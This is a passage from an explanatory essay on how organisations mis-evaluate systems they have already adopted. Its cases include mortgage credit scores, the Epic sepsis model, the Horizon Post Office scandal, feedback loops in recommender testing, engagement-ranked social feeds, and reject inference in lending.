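Adopters can have the same effect by publishing their test results as well as their choices. A hospital that adopts a system because others have, despite its own unfavourable test, then still adds that result to the shared evidence. Enough unfavourable results will eventually change what later hospitals do. Experience after adoption can also lead adopters to change their minds. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero to 60% in two years because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later, the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse.

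Real buyers talk to one another, have different needs and sometimes have no choice. Many also run no tests, so their adoption is weaker evidence than it is in the model. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish cascades from conformity caused by penalties or by the advantages of a shared standard, and note that such conformity becomes harder to shift as more people join. The use of credit scores in mortgage lending is mostly conformity of this kind.

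### Credit scores in American mortgages

For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only one credit score, an older model called Classic FICO, on the loans they bought. A lender that wanted to sell them loans had to use it, whatever the lender thought of its accuracy. The lender's use of the score was therefore almost no evidence that the score was good.

In a submission to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the two companies, FICO nevertheless described its models as "tested and proven by thousands of lenders". It argued that the companies could adopt newer FICO versions knowing that lenders, rating agencies, investors and regulators had scrutinised and accepted them. But lenders had to use the score, so their acceptance was little evidence of its validity beyond any tests they had run.

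Classic FICO did reasonably well when the two companies tested it. FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) describes how each company used its own loans and applications to compare it with two newer models, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. The regulator concluded that requiring a different score would bring "only marginal benefits". The companies' own underwriting software predicted defaults more precisely than any of the scores alone because it also used information such as income and assets. Replacing the score would have taken the two companies 12 to 18 months, and FHFA (2019) records that mortgage insurers asked for 24. Keeping a familiar score can be a sound decision when the alternative is only slightly better and slow to adopt.

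The companies began requiring Classic FICO long before it was formally validated. Congress ordered a validation process in 2018, and the regulator announced that Classic FICO had passed in November 2020. In October 2022 the regulator approved two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. FHFA (2022) called both more accurate than Classic FICO in a fact sheet that gave no figures.

The companies have since published the data an outsider needs to check that claim. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores*, they released a decade of historical VantageScore 4.0 scores in July 2024 and the first FICO 10T scores in July 2026, covering loans they acquired from April 2013 to September 2025. Public information like this can break a cascade, but analysts still disagree about what it shows. National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Fires Back* reports that the Urban Institute, a research organisation, found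 VantageScore 4.0 ahead of Classic FICO by 3.4%. FICO's own analysis found 10T ahead of Classic FICO by 18.8% on a measure of how well a score separates people who default from people who repay. An opinion article in National Mortgage News puts Classic FICO slightly ahead of VantageScore on two of three measures when the sample includes all borrowers.

One source of disagreement is that the companies bought few loans with a Classic FICO score under 620, which FICO says makes Classic FICO look worse than it is. Another is who funds the research. FICO commissioned *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana, 2026), which compared all three scores on 46 million mortgages. The data are public, so anyone who distrusts the sponsor can repeat the calculation.

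VantageScore 4.0 became available to a limited group of lenders in spring 2026 and to all lenders in September. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software that September included a VantageScore. An application can include the score without the lender relying on it, since the lender Pennymac requires both FICO and VantageScore on some loans.

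Price also explains part of the uptake. Lenders once had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before pricing a loan, but since October 1 the two companies have applied the same fees to both scores. A borrower whose VantageScore is the higher of the two can now get a cheaper loan. Rocket Mortgage, which is making VantageScore its preferred model for loans it sells directly, said that borrowers who saved money by using VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing. These savings are not evidence that the score predicts defaults better.

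FICO 10T remains further off. Once gives April 2028 as the target for a limited rollout and September 2028 for broad use, though the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both newer models from January 2027. Classic FICO has no retirement date. Lenders therefore relied for years on a score that had not passed a formal validation, while FICO 10T, which passed in 2022, is not due for broad use until almost six years later.

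### The Epic sepsis model

American hospitals had more freedom than mortgage lenders. Many of them keep patient records in software from Epic, which offered a sepsis model as part of it. The model calculates a risk score repeatedly during a patient's stay and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and the main public evidence they had of its accuracy came from Epic. Each hospital could reasonably assume that others had checked the model, but later adopters could not learn from any check a hospital kept to itself, just as in the cascade model.

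*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's ranking accuracy was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

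The researchers then set the alert at a score within the range Epic recommended. At that setting, the model flagged 18% of all stays yet missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, so staff would have had many false alarms to check. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about 7% of all sepsis cases. An alert could have made the most difference for these patients.

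Epic replied that the study had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before they switch the model on. That is a fair point about the alert threshold, but changing the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms. It doesn't change how accurately the model ranks patients by risk. Different definitions of sepsis may explain some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

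The results also came from only one medical centre. A model that predicts poorly can still be useful if staff respond well to its alerts. In a randomised trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2021) sent the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and not for others. Patients in the alert group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. The trial tested the alert together with the pharmacists' response, so a hospital that installed only the alert might not get the same benefit.

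In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the Epic model ranked patients no better than chance before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The model had apparently been relying on evidence of the doctors' own suspicions in the patient record, such as orders for tests and drugs.

The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised its definition of when sepsis begins, made its model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The Michigan figures describe the older version, so they can't show how well the newer one works. Local training also makes one hospital's results a weaker guide to another's, so hospitals using the newer version have more reason to publish their own tests.

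### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In England, a rule of evidence allowed courts to trust a computer without anyone having tested it. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible and often prosecuted. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data.

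Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found it burdensome and unsuited to modern systems. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Defendants therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

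At the 2010 trial of the sub-postmaster Seema Misra, the prosecution cited Horizon's years of service in thousands of branches as a sign that it was reliable. But a fault could affect a few branches while most ran smoothly. When that happened, the Post Office blamed the missing money on error or theft by the sub-postmaster, so the system's failures could leave its reputation intact.

The civil case *Bates v Post Office* led to an independent check of Horizon. In 2019, after hearing from experts who had examined the system and its error records, the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. It described the original version of Horizon as "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

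How much the presumption contributed is debatable. Some defendants pleaded guilty, so no court examined the computer evidence in their cases. Misra's lawyers did call an expert to challenge Horizon. The Court of Appeal mainly faulted the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems it knew about, and disclosure would have allowed defendants to rebut the presumption. Still, the presumption let prosecutors treat the system as reliable without first proving it.

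The 2024 Act left the presumption in place. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on changing it for criminal cases. Returning to section 69 would bring back the old burden, and nearly every prosecution now involves some computer record. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021) proposed a compromise in which the party relying on a system would first hand over its error logs, audits and similar records. That party would only have to prove that faults had not affected the evidence if those records gave cause for concern.

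### Certificates in place of performance

A buyer who can't examine a product may look for an official mark instead. Public agencies are often in this position. According to *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, some agencies have made it worse by giving a vendor all their data to analyse and forgetting to keep any back for a test.

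People interviewed by Health Education England, then the training body for England's National Health Service (NHS), said that few of the AI products NHS organisations were considering had been tested by third parties or studied on live patients. Many vendors instead offered their regulatory certification, such as the British UKCA mark or the European CE mark, as evidence of performance. Buyers and academics judged certification inadequate as evidence for algorithms that influence clinical decisions.

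As of April 2023, when the agency last reviewed its page, the British mark required developers to test a model on data separate from the training data, but both sets could come from the same source. The rules did not require an independent tester or a study on live patients. A model could meet them and still do badly in a hospital with different patients or equipment. Health Education England cites research in which many models performed significantly worse on data from a new source.

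Certification is still some evidence, because a product without the mark may not have passed even the developer's own test. But it is a mistake to count the certificate and the developer's test as separate evidence when the certificate may rest on that same test. In response to the demand for more evidence, vendors told the interviewers that randomised trials are expensive and slow, and that patients could benefit sooner if the NHS accepted other kinds of study. A hospital can do such a study without waiting for a trial, for example by first running the model on its own past records, which would at least show whether the model is still accurate there.

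### When following others is reasonable

Copying is often the best choice for the organization doing it. In the cascade model, a hospital that copies a line of adopters is right 71% of the time, compared with 67% if it relies on its own test. A small clinic with no statistician may have no test of its own. A lender that wants to sell loans to Fannie Mae has to use a score Fannie Mae accepts, even if it knows of a better one. And if a product is cheap, easy to drop and unlikely to hurt anyone, choosing the popular one saves effort at little risk.

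Where errors have serious consequences, a buyer should find out how many of the earlier adopters tested the system, what the tests found and whether they reached their results independently. One published result from a hospital with similar patients and the same version of the software is better evidence than a list of a hundred customers. A lack of complaints from those customers is weaker evidence, because a hospital can notice a false alarm within hours but may never learn that an earlier alert would have saved a patient.

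Buyers can also prevent a cascade. If several hospitals are considering the same product, each can test it on its own patients and record the result before hearing from the others. They can then publish all the results, including those from hospitals that decided not to buy.

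## Recommender systems judged on data they produced

A video service has no independent record of what its users like, only a log of clicks on videos that its recommender mostly chose. A hospital, by contrast, can test a sepsis model against illnesses that patients developed whether or not the model predicted them.

Suppose the deployed recommender picks ten videos out of a million for a user, who clicks on one. Later, the service's engineers compare the deployed recommender with a possible replacement by hiding some of the stored clicks and checking how often each system would have predicted them. A candidate that would have picked the same ten videos has a good chance of predicting the click. A candidate that would have picked a video the user would have liked far more gets no credit for it, because the user never had a chance to click on it. This feedback loop favours the deployed system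 and candidates that resemble it.

Users also search for things and follow links from friends, so not all of the log comes from the recommender. Evaluators have to measure how much the recommender distorts it.

### Two recommenders that never changed

Viadeo was a French professional network whose members could list skills, such as project management, on their profiles. It ran two campaigns suggesting skills for members to add, 330 and 430 days after launching the feature. *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2015) uses these campaigns to study how a company's recommendations affect its offline tests.

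They used a common test that picks a member at random, hides one of the member's skills and checks whether that skill is among the recommender's five suggestions. The recommender's score is the share of hidden skills it suggests.

The researchers then built two recommenders that couldn't improve or deteriorate, because each suggested the same five skills to everyone throughout. The first list held the five skills Viadeo recommended most between days 320 and 480. The second held the five skills most common on day 300 among those Viadeo never recommended in that period. As the campaigns went on, the first list's score rose by more than 25% and the second's fell by 33%.

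For example, suppose a member has four skills, one of which is on the second list. The test hides that skill one time in four. If the member then accepts two of Viadeo's suggestions, the profile has six skills, and the test hides the skill on the second list only one time in six. The second list's expected score on this member falls by a third, although the member still has the skill and the list still suggests it.

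Members may have accepted the suggestions because they were accurate, in which case some of the first list's gain was warranted. But accepting a suggested skill takes almost no effort, and the study had no separate evidence of which skills members really had. The paper also gives its dataset size as 18,294 members in one place and 34,448 in another, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

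A company choosing between recommender systems risks staying with the first one it picks. As users respond to that system's suggestions, its score rises, and the scores of systems that would have suggested other things fall.

de Myttenaere and colleagues tried to correct the test by changing how it picks the skill to hide. Normally, each of a member's skills is equally likely. They gave every skill a weight instead:

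chance of hiding a skill = its weight / total weight of all the member's skills

In the example above, weights of 1 for the four original skills and 0.5 for the two new ones would make the chance of hiding each original skill one in five. Lower weights for the new skills would bring that chance closer to one in four. A computer adjusted the weights until the test hid each skill about as often, across all members, as it would have before the campaigns.

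Reweighting only the 20 skills whose frequency had changed most made the first list's score fairly stable. The second list's score had fallen because many other skills had each become slightly more common, so more skills had to be reweighted. The method worked less well on collaborative filtering, a common technique that suggests what similar users have chosen. The scores of two such recommenders dropped sharply after the first campaign, and reweighting recovered only part of the loss. The weights correct only for how common each skill is, and the campaigns had also changed which skills appeared together on profiles.

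The remedy also assumes that the frequencies before the campaigns were correct. If members had really begun to learn new skills since then, the weights would remove that change along with the distortion.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being shown

A more general correction, inverse propensity weighting, counts each click as one divided by the probability that the deployed system would show the clicked item, called the item's propensity. A click on a rarely shown item therefore counts for more.

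Suppose a recommender fills 1,000 slots with one of two items. It shows A 900 times and B 100 times.

| Item | Times shown | Chance of being shown | Clicks | Clicks ÷ chance | Estimated click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.9 | 45 | 50 | 5% |
| B | 100 | 0.1 | 8 | 80 | 8% |

A received more raw clicks than B, 45 to 8. The weighted figures estimate the clicks each item would have received if it had filled all 1,000 slots, and on that measure B is ahead, 80 to 50.

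When the log is this simple, the method just divides clicks by showings. It becomes useful when the system shows different things to different people. Suppose half of the 1,000 slots belong to jazz fans and B is a jazz record. The recommender showed B to 60 fans, six of whom clicked, and to 40 other people, two of whom clicked. The chance of seeing B was 0.12 for a fan (60 out of 500) and 0.08 for anyone else (40 out of 500). The weighted total is 6/0.12 + 2/0.08 = 75 clicks, or 7.5% of the 1,000 slots. The simple rate of 8% was slightly too high because fans were over-represented among the people who saw B.

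The correction is accurate on average, but the estimate from a single log can still be far off. B's estimate comes from only 100 showings and has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, nearly as large as its 3-point lead over A. The error is much larger for items with a smaller chance of being shown. If the recommender gives item C a one-in-a-thousand chance and shows it once, C's estimated click rate is 100% if that user clicks and 0% if not. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent such swings, but capping brings back some of the bias.

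Weighting can't help with an item that the recommender never shows. The item has no clicks to weight, so a new system that relied on recommending it would score zero even if everyone would have loved it. Weighting also can't show what other people think of an item shown only to fans. Lenders have a similar problem with the applicants they reject.

The method also requires accurate probabilities of the system showing each item. A system that always shows its top ten items has zero probability of showing any others, and many companies don't record these probabilities. Researchers who use public datasets usually have to guess them from each item's popularity.

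### Checking offline tests against random choices

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, tested how well such corrections work on two datasets in which people had also rated randomly picked items. One came from Yahoo!'s music service, where 5,400 users each rated ten random songs in addition to the ratings the service had collected in normal use. The other came from a simulated online coat shop, where 290 people each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 random ones.

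The researchers trained 104 models on most of the ordinary ratings, and many of the models were versions of the same method at different sizes. They ranked the models once by their scores on the remaining ordinary ratings and again by their scores on the random items. They compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

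| How the models were ranked | Agreement with random test, Yahoo! | Agreement with random test, coats |
|---|---|---|
| Standard offline test | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Two groups of items scored separately, then combined | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Most popular items left out | 0.72 | 0.51 |

The standard test and the random test ranked about four in five pairs of models in the same order on the Yahoo! data, and about three in five on the coat data. Chance alone would produce agreement on half the pairs.

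A few very popular items caused much of the distortion. Five of Yahoo!'s 1,000 songs accounted for 8% of the test ratings. One model beat another by 0.270 to 0.266 on the standard test because it did far better on those five songs. It lost by 0.218 to 0.250 on the other 995, and it also lost narrowly on the random songs. The researchers proposed scoring popular and less popular items separately, then weighting each group's score by its number of ratings. This method reversed the two models' ranking and agreed with the random test significantly better than the standard test did, though ignoring the popular items did as well or better.

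Inverse propensity weighting gave no significant improvement. Jadidinejad and colleagues had to estimate the propensities from popularity, so the result is weak evidence about companies that record their own. The bias in the coat data also differs from the bias at Viadeo, because people picked the non-random coats themselves. A test on random songs gives an obscure track as much weight as a hit, although a music service may care more about accurate predictions for hits. Even so, choosing among these models by the standard test would often have meant choosing the wrong one.

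Better scoring can't undo the effects the feedback loop has already had on people's behaviour. Nobody knows what users of a real service would have chosen without the recommender, so Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a service in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They created communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and gave every item a known value to each user. New items arrived at every step, and each user picked one item, influenced by personal taste and the item's position in the recommendations.

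When the simulated service trained its recommender only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then less so again. When it retrained at every step on the choices so far, those choices kept growing more alike, beyond what a perfect recommender would have produced and without a matching gain in value to users. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'. A company looking only at its log could mistake this for success, because people who behave alike are easier to predict.

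In the simulation, tastes never change and a second similar item is worth as much as the first. Chaney and colleagues think a more realistic treatment of variety would increase the losses. The simulation shows how the loop could harm users, but it can't show how much any real service has harmed them.

### What a live test leaves out

An A/B test removes the circularity from the scoring. It randomly assigns users to each version and scores that version on their clicks on its own suggestions, so a candidate with unusual but better suggestions can outscore the deployed system. The winner's figures still tend to be inflated because it was picked for its high score, but the deployed system no longer gains an advantage from having produced the logged data.

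A live comparison of two recommenders still depends on what the company logs and for how long. COTTI's developers compared their promotions recommender with the old one for ten days. In the industry's experience, users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so a ten-day test may measure their first reaction and miss the habits they form later.

Users' history with the old system can also affect the test. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Among users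 who began on the algorithmic feed, the figure was about 10% whether or not they switched.

The researchers think this happens because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is turned off. If so, a company that turns its algorithm off for some users for a few weeks may conclude that the algorithm has little effect, because those users' feeds still include posts from accounts it led them to follow.

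Gauthier and colleagues also found that turning the algorithm on raised a survey-based index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on people's wellbeing. Someone who measured only engagement would have concluded that the algorithm was an improvement.

### Facebook's 2018 feed change

Facebook's experience shows how a measure can diverge from the good it was chosen to represent. In January 2018, the company changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said the change would be good for people's wellbeing and that he expected them to spend less time on the site.

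A ranking system can't measure whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook counted things it could log. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in September 2021, a like earned one point, a plain reshare earned five and a substantial comment earned 30. But a long argument between strangers also produces many comments. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it did well under the new scoring. The company replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed.

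An ordinary A/B test would probably have missed the publishers' response. While only a few per cent of users have a new ranking, publishers have little reason to write for it, so the test shows how the new system ranks the kind of posts they were already writing. Publishers change what they write after full release, when every user has the new ranking and no comparison group remains.

Replies may be causing a similar problem on X. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their personal values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Users tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated negatively with users' values,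 at −0.15.

People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but their replies matched their values much less closely, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who keeps arguing with a certain kind of post could therefore see more of it, argue more and see still more. Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Their data on individual engagement were limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

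### Engagement and what users say they want

The most direct way to find out whether people want the posts they engage with is to ask them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person and, at the same moment, the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated each tweet, in random order and without being told which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

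Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm chose also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter had found in internal experiments that the same algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so an increase in time spent did not mean that users preferred the political tweets they were shown.

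Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. By contrast, in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds and ended up with about as many opposing views as the engagement-ranked feed had. Their feeds also resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did.

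Unlike those two studies, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed what people saw from day to day, on three platforms at once. The analysis covered 9,386 American recruits who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The extension left 2,729 people's feeds unchanged and randomly assigned the rest to one of five alternative rankings, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of these moved up posts that a classifier rated compassionate or well reasoned, and one of the two also moved down insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 credible sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes or were likely to interest both parties.

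Averaged over the five rankings, the results depended on what was measured:

| Measure | Change against the platforms' own ranking |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | down 0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | down 0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | up 0.32 minutes a day |
| Gap between warmth towards own party and the other party, out of 100 | down 1.5 points |
| Users' reports of their experiences on social media | worse by 0.038 standard deviations |

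Rankings that academics had designed for another purpose kept desktop users on X longer than X's own ranking did, so X's decision to deploy its ranking was weak evidence that it was the best by the usual commercial measure.

Users also reported a worse experience with the alternative rankings, mainly because of the one that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes, even though both appeared to increase time on X. A company that judged those two by time on X would have kept them, but it would have been more likely to drop them if it had gone by what users reported. The main results don't break down the experience figures by platform, so people may have disliked the changes more on one site than another.

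All these effects are small. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it couldn't give publishers a reason to post differently. For those reasons, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce hostility more, but they can't confirm that from this experiment.

### The platforms' defence

Platforms have good reasons to use engagement. They get billions of clicks and few survey answers, and people may say in a survey that they want serious news and then never read it. Cunningham points out in *Ranking by Engagement* that, in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds return at substantially higher rates over the long run than people with chronological ones. Returning for months is better evidence of satisfaction than clicking once on an irritating headline.

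That evidence supports ranking by engagement over hardly ranking at all, but not over other ways of ranking. People may also return out of habit or because their friends are on the site.

Companies also say they no longer rely on engagement alone. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on survey answers to predict how well a short video matches a person's interests. Facebook gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and moves those with a low one down. Meta reports more niche videos, fewer generic popular ones and higher rates of likes, shares and follows.

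This improves on clicks because users report their interest directly in the survey. But most of the gains Meta lists are forms of engagement, so they can't show whether users would choose the new feed if asked. Surveys about videos people have watched also miss the videos the old ranking didn't show them. To learn about those, Facebook would have to show some of them to a random sample of users and ask whether they were interested.

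## Credit scores judged only on the people who were accepted

A lender finds out whether someone will repay only by lending to them. If a lender wrongly rejects a reliable borrower because of their score, there is no loan and so no record of the mistake. Outcomes known only for the cases a system or person chose to accept are called selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 700 would repay and 300 would default. The next table compares two scores the lender could use.

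| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and repaid | 380 | 646 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 20 | 34 |
| Default rate the lender sees | 5% | 5% |
| Refused but would have repaid | 320 | 54 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 280 | 266 |

Both scores produce a default rate of 5%, but score A turns away 320 of the 700 reliable applicants, while score B turns away only 54. A lender using score A can't fill in the last two rows, so it may take the 5% as a sign that the score works well.

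A lender can lack repayment outcomes for most of its applicants. LendingClub, an American online lender, has published data on both its loans and the applications it refused. For 2012, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans with known outcomes, 8,644 of them defaults, and 337,277 refusals. The known outcomes alone are consistent with a default rate among all applicants of anywhere from about 2%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

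Differences between loan officers' decisions can narrow this gap in the evidence. If applicants reach officers at random and one officer is more lenient, that officer's extra approvals show whether some applicants whom a stricter colleague would have refused repay their loans. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) traces this approach to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. The approach can't help with people whom every officer refuses, or when a lender applies one automated score to everybody, because there are no differing decisions to compare.

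Without outcomes for refused applicants, it is easy to fall into the data circle. *AI-BAAM* (2025) built a scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia from approved applicants, then ran it on 264 rejected ones. The paper took the results as evidence that the rejections had been data-driven and that the scorecard could be extended to new kinds of applicant. But it compared the scorecard's predictions with earlier refusals, not with repayments, so if the refusals were mistaken, a scorecard that agreed with them was mistaken too.

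### Missing at random and not at random

Whether accepted borrowers can stand in for refused ones depends on how the lender made its decisions. Statisticians say the refused applicants' outcomes are missing at random if the decisions depended only on recorded facts, such as income and past debts. In symbols:

P(accepted | record, outcome) = P(accepted | record)

So among people with the same record, those who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than those who would default. This holds if every decision follows a documented score and staff never overrule it. The name is confusing because the decisions need not be random.

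Outcomes are missing not at random if something absent from the lender's records affects both the decision and the repayment. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject applicants with a county court judgment, a British court ruling over an unpaid debt, when the score doesn't include such judgments. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and staff refuse 20 of them because of a judgment. If 5% of the other 80 default and 40% of the 20 would have, the lender's data show a default rate of 5%, but the true rate for all 100 is 12%. *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2005) describes this as an omitted-variable problem, since the model lacks a variable that affected the earlier decisions.

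Even when outcomes are missing at random, a strict cutoff leaves no accepted applicants to compare with those below it. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports that in LendingClub's 2014 data, the lowest credit score on any funded loan was 662, and about two-thirds of the declined applications were below it. A model trained on the funded loans has to extrapolate from borrowers with higher scores to predict how those applicants would repay.

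### How wrong a lender's own figures can be

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender to see how far its records could mislead it.

1. They generated artificial applicants with known characteristics and known outcomes. The lender approved part of the first batch using a simple rule, much like ranking people by a credit bureau's score.
2. The lender learned the outcomes of the approved applicants only, and trained its own score on them.
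3. It used this score to approve the safest-looking part of the next batch, added those outcomes to its data and retrained the score.
4. It repeated the third step for 500 batches.

The researchers also kept a representative sample of applicants whose outcomes were all known. They measured the share of loans that would go bad if the lender accepted the applicants with the best scores, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. When they tested the score on people the lender had already accepted, this share appeared to be about 1.4%. On the representative sample, it was about 21%.

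The gap is so large because earlier versions of the score had already screened the accepted group. The best 20% to 40% of that group are the safest of people who had all looked safe, whereas new applicants include many of the kind the lender used to refuse. A lender that set aside money for losses of only 1.4% would soon be in trouble.

The researchers then used real loans from Monedo, a German company that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants without scoring them, to get a representative sample. Of these, 66% fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had accepted based on their scores.

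The random loans also allow a rough estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid. The paper gives Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%. Taking 30%, and assuming that the random sample resembles the company's usual applicants:

66% = 0.3 × 39% + 0.7 × bad rate among refused applicants

This gives a bad rate of about 78% among the refused, so about 22% of them would have repaid. That share is 27% if the acceptance rate is 20%, and 16% if it is 40%. Most of the people Monedo refused would not have repaid, but at least one in seven would have, and Monedo could not have learned this from its ordinary records.

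### Estimating accuracy when outcomes are missing

Credit scores are usually judged by the same ranking accuracy that researchers used for the Epic sepsis model. This measure, called the AUC ("area under the curve"), is the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. With two defaulters and three repayers, for example, there are six pairs to compare, and a score that ranks five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83.

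Kozodoi and colleagues trained credit-scoring models on Monedo's accepted borrowers, estimated their AUC from the company's ordinary data and checked the estimates against the random loans. Estimates based on accepted borrowers alone had a typical error of 0.123. The true AUC was about 0.80, so an error of that size could put the estimate at about 0.68 or 0.92.

Such estimates may not even help a lender choose between models. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) trained versions of one model with different settings and ranked them by AUC, once on accepted applicants and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so picking the best version on accepted applicants was about as good as picking one at random. The versions were all of the same type, so the rankings might agree better for models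 that differ more.

The 2024 paper's remedy, called Bayesian evaluation, brings the refused applicants back into the test:

1. Take accepted and refused applicants from the same period, in the proportions the lender normally sees.
2. Give each refused applicant a probability of default, using the score from the original decision or the score in use now.
3. Draw an outcome for each refused applicant at random with that probability. Someone with a 60% probability becomes a defaulter in about six draws out of ten.
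4. Calculate the AUC, or any other measure, on the whole group, using real outcomes for the accepted and drawn outcomes for the refused.
5. Repeat the draws and average the results until the average stops changing.

Suppose five of 100 accepted applicants defaulted, and 100 refused applicants have an average default probability of 60%. The estimated default rate for all 200 applicants is then 32.5%, but a test on accepted applicants alone would give 5%.

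The next table shows the typical error of each method on Monedo's data. The share of bad loans is again an average over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. Reweighting gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble refused ones, just as recommender tests give extra weight to rarely shown items.

| Method | Error in AUC | Error in share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
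| Reweighting | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Bayesian evaluation did far better than the alternatives. This may seem suspicious, because its probabilities for refused applicants come from the same kind of score it is testing. If the score is wrong about those applicants, the outcomes drawn from its probabilities will be wrong in the same direction, which is a milder form of the data circle.

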